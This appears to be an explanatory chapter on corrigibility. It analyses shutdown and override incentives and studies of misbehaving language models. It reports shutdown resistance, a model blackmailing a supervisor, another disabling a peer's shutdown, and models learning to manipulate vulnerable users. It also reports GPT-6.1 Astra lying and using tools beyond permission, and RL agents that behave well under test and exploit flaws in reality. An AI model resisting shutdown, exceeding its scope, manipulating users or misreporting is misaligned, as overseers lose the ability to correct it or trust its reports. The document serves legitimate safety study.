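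Unlike a strict ban on control incentives, Thorstad's conditions also let agents encourage shutdown, which matters when an assistant discovers that its own work is dangerous. Nayebi's deference term takes points from the assistant if it shuts itself down, so it has to wait for the human to say "stop", whereas Thorstad's conditions allow it to urge the human to say so. An assistant that provoked "stop" on harmless tasks just to collect a reward for halting would still fail Thorstad's conditions, because it would not be pursuing its goals competently.

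Dividing the command into C and M leaves open what to do about information. The clarifying question in the earlier example made the human's commands more accurate by changing what they said. A path-specific score that excludes effects through C therefore gives the assistant no credit for asking, and the assistant won't ask if asking carries any penalty. But the human's ability to speak and be heard is of limited use if the human doesn't know what is happening.

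Carey and Everitt propose an agent that maximises its task reward subject to constraints, which include certainty that the agent will obey and that the human will be vigilant. Such an agent has to make sure that people know enough to say "stop" when they should. But the definition of vigilance refers to the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could just tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that need less knowledge, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, training the agent to explain the plan's consequences, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. They expect some of these to fall short of the certainty that their theorem requires.

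Another option is to treat some of the routes by which the assistant influences the command as legitimate, as some definitions of fairness do for routes from race to a decision. A designer could give the assistant credit for teaching the human about the task but not for pressuring the human. This requires a model that separates teaching from pressure, although a single report can do both. If the assistant tells the human nine true and reassuring facts about a task and leaves out the tenth, the human knows more but may also be more likely to say "go" to something harmful.

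## Learning algorithms and tests on trained systems

Indifference methods and path-specific scores work by changing which policy is best, so they affect a real system only if its training finds that policy or one close to it.

Even the original assistant could fail to find its best policy if it learns by trial and error. Suppose that, for each command, it keeps working until its average payoff from working falls below 0, the payoff for halting. After "go", one task in 82 is harmful and loses 50. If any of the first five tasks is harmful, the average becomes negative. The assistant then stops working after "go" and never collects the data that would correct the average. This happens to about 6% of assistants that learn this way. Working after "stop" averages −20, so they soon halt on that command too. They end up halting whatever the command, even though the command has a response incentive.

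Occasional random experiments would solve this problem. But an algorithm that experiments enough and converges as its designers intended can still settle on a suboptimal policy, because its learning rule treats the environment as if it had a different causal graph.

### When a human overrides the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning (RL), where an agent learns from rewards. In the usual model, the agent is in some state s, its policy π chooses an action, and the action determines the reward and the next state. Langlois and Everitt add an override rule,

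P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is just π(a | s). A supervisor who blocks dangerous actions changes it, and so does a damaged motor. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects an agent's plans before letting it continue.

In the diagram, the decision is the entire policy Π, because the agent doesn't fully control its individual actions. The override rule has arrows to the actions. It also has an information link to Π, because the agent can learn about overrides during training. An agent that learns to avoid overrides must choose its policy according to the override rule, so avoidance involves a response incentive on that rule. Designers want the agent to accept overrides, so the response is unwelcome here.

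The incentive requires two paths from the override rule to the same reward, one through the policy and one that bypasses it. The place where they meet shows how the agent could benefit. If they meet at an action, as in P_A → A ← Π, the agent may gain by changing its policy to avoid triggering an override, for example by appearing harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial policy incentive. If the path through the policy first passes through a state, the agent may gain by steering towards states with fewer overrides, for example by disabling an off switch, which they call an adversarial state incentive. Everitt and colleagues describe the underlying graphical test as a test for path-specific response incentives.

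### Four ways to learn from the same experience

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms, and the assistant example illustrates how they differ. In the version used here, engineers have hard-coded the assistant to halt on "stop", whatever it is doing. As before, it earns 10 for working and 0 for halting. The human says "stop" 18% of the time unless the assistant sways them, and swaying them reduces its reward by 0.5.

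| Algorithm | How it values the step after the first decision | Leave the human alone | Sway the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward the whole policy actually earns | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Q-learning | By the best available action | 10 | 9.5 |
| Virtual Sarsa | By the action the policy chooses | 10 | 9.5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action that actually takes place | 8.2 | 9.5 |

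Evolution strategies, a form of black-box optimisation, try out whole policies and keep variations that earn more reward, so they take every causal effect into account, including the effect of overrides. The other three algorithms keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. To update an estimate, they add the reward just received to an estimate for the next step.

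Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, as though nobody could override the next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges to the optimal policy for an environment without overrides if it keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy because it uses the action its own policy selects, whether or not that action takes place. In effect, both algorithms leave out the arrows from the override rule to the actions. With either algorithm, the assistant therefore plans as if the human were certain to say "go", much as it would under utility indifference, although it gets no compensation for stopping.

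Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores them when choosing the current action. It therefore has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive. It may also fail to settle on any policy, and Langlois and Everitt construct a small environment in which no policy satisfies its equations.

These differences depend on what the training data record as the action. If the human stops the assistant and the log records "halt", the Q-learning estimate for working stays at 10. If the log records "work" with a payoff of 0, the estimate falls to 8.2 and a Q-learning assistant sways the human. An engineer could introduce a reason to avoid "stop" by changing how the log records actions, without changing the reward or the algorithm.

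### The experiments

One experiment models a supervisor who tests an agent in simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the task it did not choose. It can complete either task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before any real task, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

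| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Attempted behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% of tasks that the agent did not choose. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An agent that chose the real task and always worked honestly would have averaged 1.8.

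The evolution strategy earned the most by behaving well in simulation and badly in reality. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best choices because their open attempts to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

The other two main experiments used gridworlds, small maps of squares that an agent crosses to reach a goal. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on the way unless the agent first pressed a button that disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made most of its later moves random.

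Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides will also ignore damage to itself, unless the designers record overrides and damage differently.

In the off-switch experiment, Langlois and Everitt kept the size of the learning steps fixed because shrinking them over time, as the convergence proofs require, made training too slow. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa then fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it.

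This early evidence comes from environments small enough for a table to hold every estimate, and today's language models do not learn that way. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Langlois and Everitt tried an early policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured whichever options the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to exploit the override and averaged 0.55. The three table-based algorithms ignored it and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the others, dividing its choices almost equally between the two better options and averaging −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work, so their theorems don't cover how a language model trained with a related method would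 treat overrides.

### One system, two descriptions

The learning system in Carey's earlier example is a Q-learner. Its influence on the next state counts as a means to its objective under one description and as a side effect under the other. If its estimates are 8.2 for leaving the human alone and 9.5 for swaying them, it sways them under either description. Its estimates come from past rewards, so even a "side effect" may be finely tuned to its objective, as Carey warns. The test for an impact incentive gives the same result under both descriptions, because the next state and the utility are both downstream of the decision.

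Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case in actor-critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor behaves as if trying to control the state, although this does not meet the single-agent definition of a control incentive. Carey suggests that more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms might determine which variables are really decisions, but he notes that the answer would still depend on which variables the analyst treats as mechanisms. Behavioural tests avoid this difficulty because they do not require anyone to decide what counts as part of the agent.

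### A test that changes only the command

Engineers can rerun a trained system from a saved state with the same random numbers but a different command, then compare the two decisions. By repeating this many times, they can record how often the decision changes and how often it changes as instructed.

| Assistant | Pairs in which the decision changes | Pairs in which it works on "go" and halts on "stop" |
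|---|---|---|
| Follows the command | 100% | 100% |
| Does the opposite | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the gauge and ignores the command | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin to decide which command means "work" | 100% | 50% |

The second measurement is needed because the first would not distinguish an obedient assistant from one that does the opposite of what it is told. Using the same random numbers matters most for the assistant that tosses a coin, because comparing overall rates instead would suggest that it ignores commands.

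If engineers can't reproduce the random numbers, they need a baseline, which they can get by running the assistant twice with the same command. An assistant that works 90% of the time regardless of the command would make different decisions in 18% of pairs by chance, whether the two commands were the same or different. The equal rates would show that the command had no effect.

Language models often answer in words, so evaluators must decide what counts as compliance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a rubric to judge how a model reacts to news of its own shutdown. Judges must consider what the model tries to do about the shutdown and disregard its tone, so a polite attempt at delay counts as resistance, but sentimental remarks alone do not. The rubric measures the model's attitude, which may differ from its obedience. A model that argues against a shutdown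 but stops when told to would count as resisting under the rubric and as obedient under Carey and Everitt's definition.

A system that obeys in all 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to situations like those in the trials. The system may respond in any way to a command it has never received, and it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In the simulation experiment, the evolution strategy's agent would have passed every simulated test.

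The test measures the response of one trained policy, so it can't establish a response incentive, which concerns all optimal policies. It also starts when the human gives the command, so it misses anything the system did earlier to influence that command. To detect such influence, engineers would have to vary the system's opportunities to influence the human and compare the resulting commands.

### Shutdown tests on language models

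Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which Thorstad regards as the most comprehensive study so far. They gave each model a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

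According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. They had instructions to finish a task but none to allow the shutdown, so the result doesn't show that they disobeyed a command to stop. When the researchers added such an instruction to the user's prompt, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

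Comparing the prompts gives a rough version of the test that changes only the command. GPT-5 and o3 responded strongly to the new instruction and in the right direction. Grok 4 also responded, but in most trials it still did not comply until the wording became extreme. Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

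Some commentators saw the results as signs of a survival drive. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, critics instead blamed ambiguous instructions and poor training incentives. A team at Google DeepMind found evidence for the critics' view. As Thorstad reports, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team explained how to carry out the shutdown. It also disappeared when the team said that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased resistance if the models were trying to survive.

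According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade replied that even strict instructions often fail to eliminate resistance, and that AI models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. Both sides may be right. Confusion about priorities seems a better explanation for the resistance than self-preservation, but someone who needs to stop a system may not have time to find wording that works.

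Thorstad objects that the study used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the problem came from Grok 4. The objection about Grok 4 applies mainly to the trials with an explicit instruction, since the three most capable models all usually resisted without one. The choice of task is a stronger reason not to generalise the results to emergencies.

Another dispute concerns prompts that stress the importance of a goal. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4, an Anthropic model, read fictional emails about its planned shutdown and then blackmailed the supervisor responsible. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress goals. The researchers added that companies hardly ever use such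 language in their own prompts.

The same article describes a study by researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, one of whom said the study's prompts contained no such emphasis. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. A test of whether a system halts itself would not have detected this behavior.

### Models that learn to influence their raters

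The shutdown studies mostly concern whether models respond to commands. Corrigibility also requires that models not seek to control humans. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) provides evidence about this second requirement. Williams and Carroll trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. In their settings, the models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get better feedback.

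Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. In causal terms, the path from the model's answer through the user's rating to the reward admits a control incentive on the rating. The user's vulnerability can also have a response incentive, because it affects which answer earns the best rating.

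A calculation shows why a model might manipulate only some users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, and all users approve of ordinary answers 60% of the time. Vulnerable users approve of manipulative answers 90% of the time, and other users approve of them 30% of the time. Manipulating everyone would reduce average approval to about 31%, while manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it from 60% to 60.6%.

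Such a small rise would be easy to overlook in the average, but the gain for each vulnerable user is large. An incentive that is weak on average can therefore be easy to learn if the model can recognise the rare cases where it matters. The same may be true of rare commands, which gives some hope that training can teach a model to follow them.

Targeting also makes manipulation harder to find. An auditor who checked conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and would need to check about 150 users to reduce that chance below 5%. A better test would change only the signs of vulnerability in a conversation and check whether the model's answer changed.

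Williams and Carroll show that a model can learn from feedback to manipulate users without anyone asking it to. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how often deployed systems manipulate real people. Williams and Carroll present their work as a warning against training on feedback that a model can game.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A decision by OpenAI suggests that staying within a user's instructions is also difficult outside experiments designed to test it. In September 2026, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the news to *The Wall Street Journal*, which interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

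OpenAI's concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra included what it calls "scope authorization". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that internal evaluations found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

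At the same time, the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task is hard. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and having it persist through obstacles. One possible reason is that when only finished tasks earn a score, stopping at a limit and giving up too early count as the same failure. That would fit the critics' explanation of the shutdown results, that training to complete tasks competes with instructions to stop. But OpenAI is still investigating the cause, and the news reports give no failure rates to compare with Palisade's.

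Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI has also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI says the Astra decision is separate. The company hopes to build later models on the same base.

Misreporting matters for control as well as honesty. A user who wrongly believes an agent has stayed within its limits has less reason to tell it to stop. Misreporting can therefore change the user's next command, even if the agent did not intend this.
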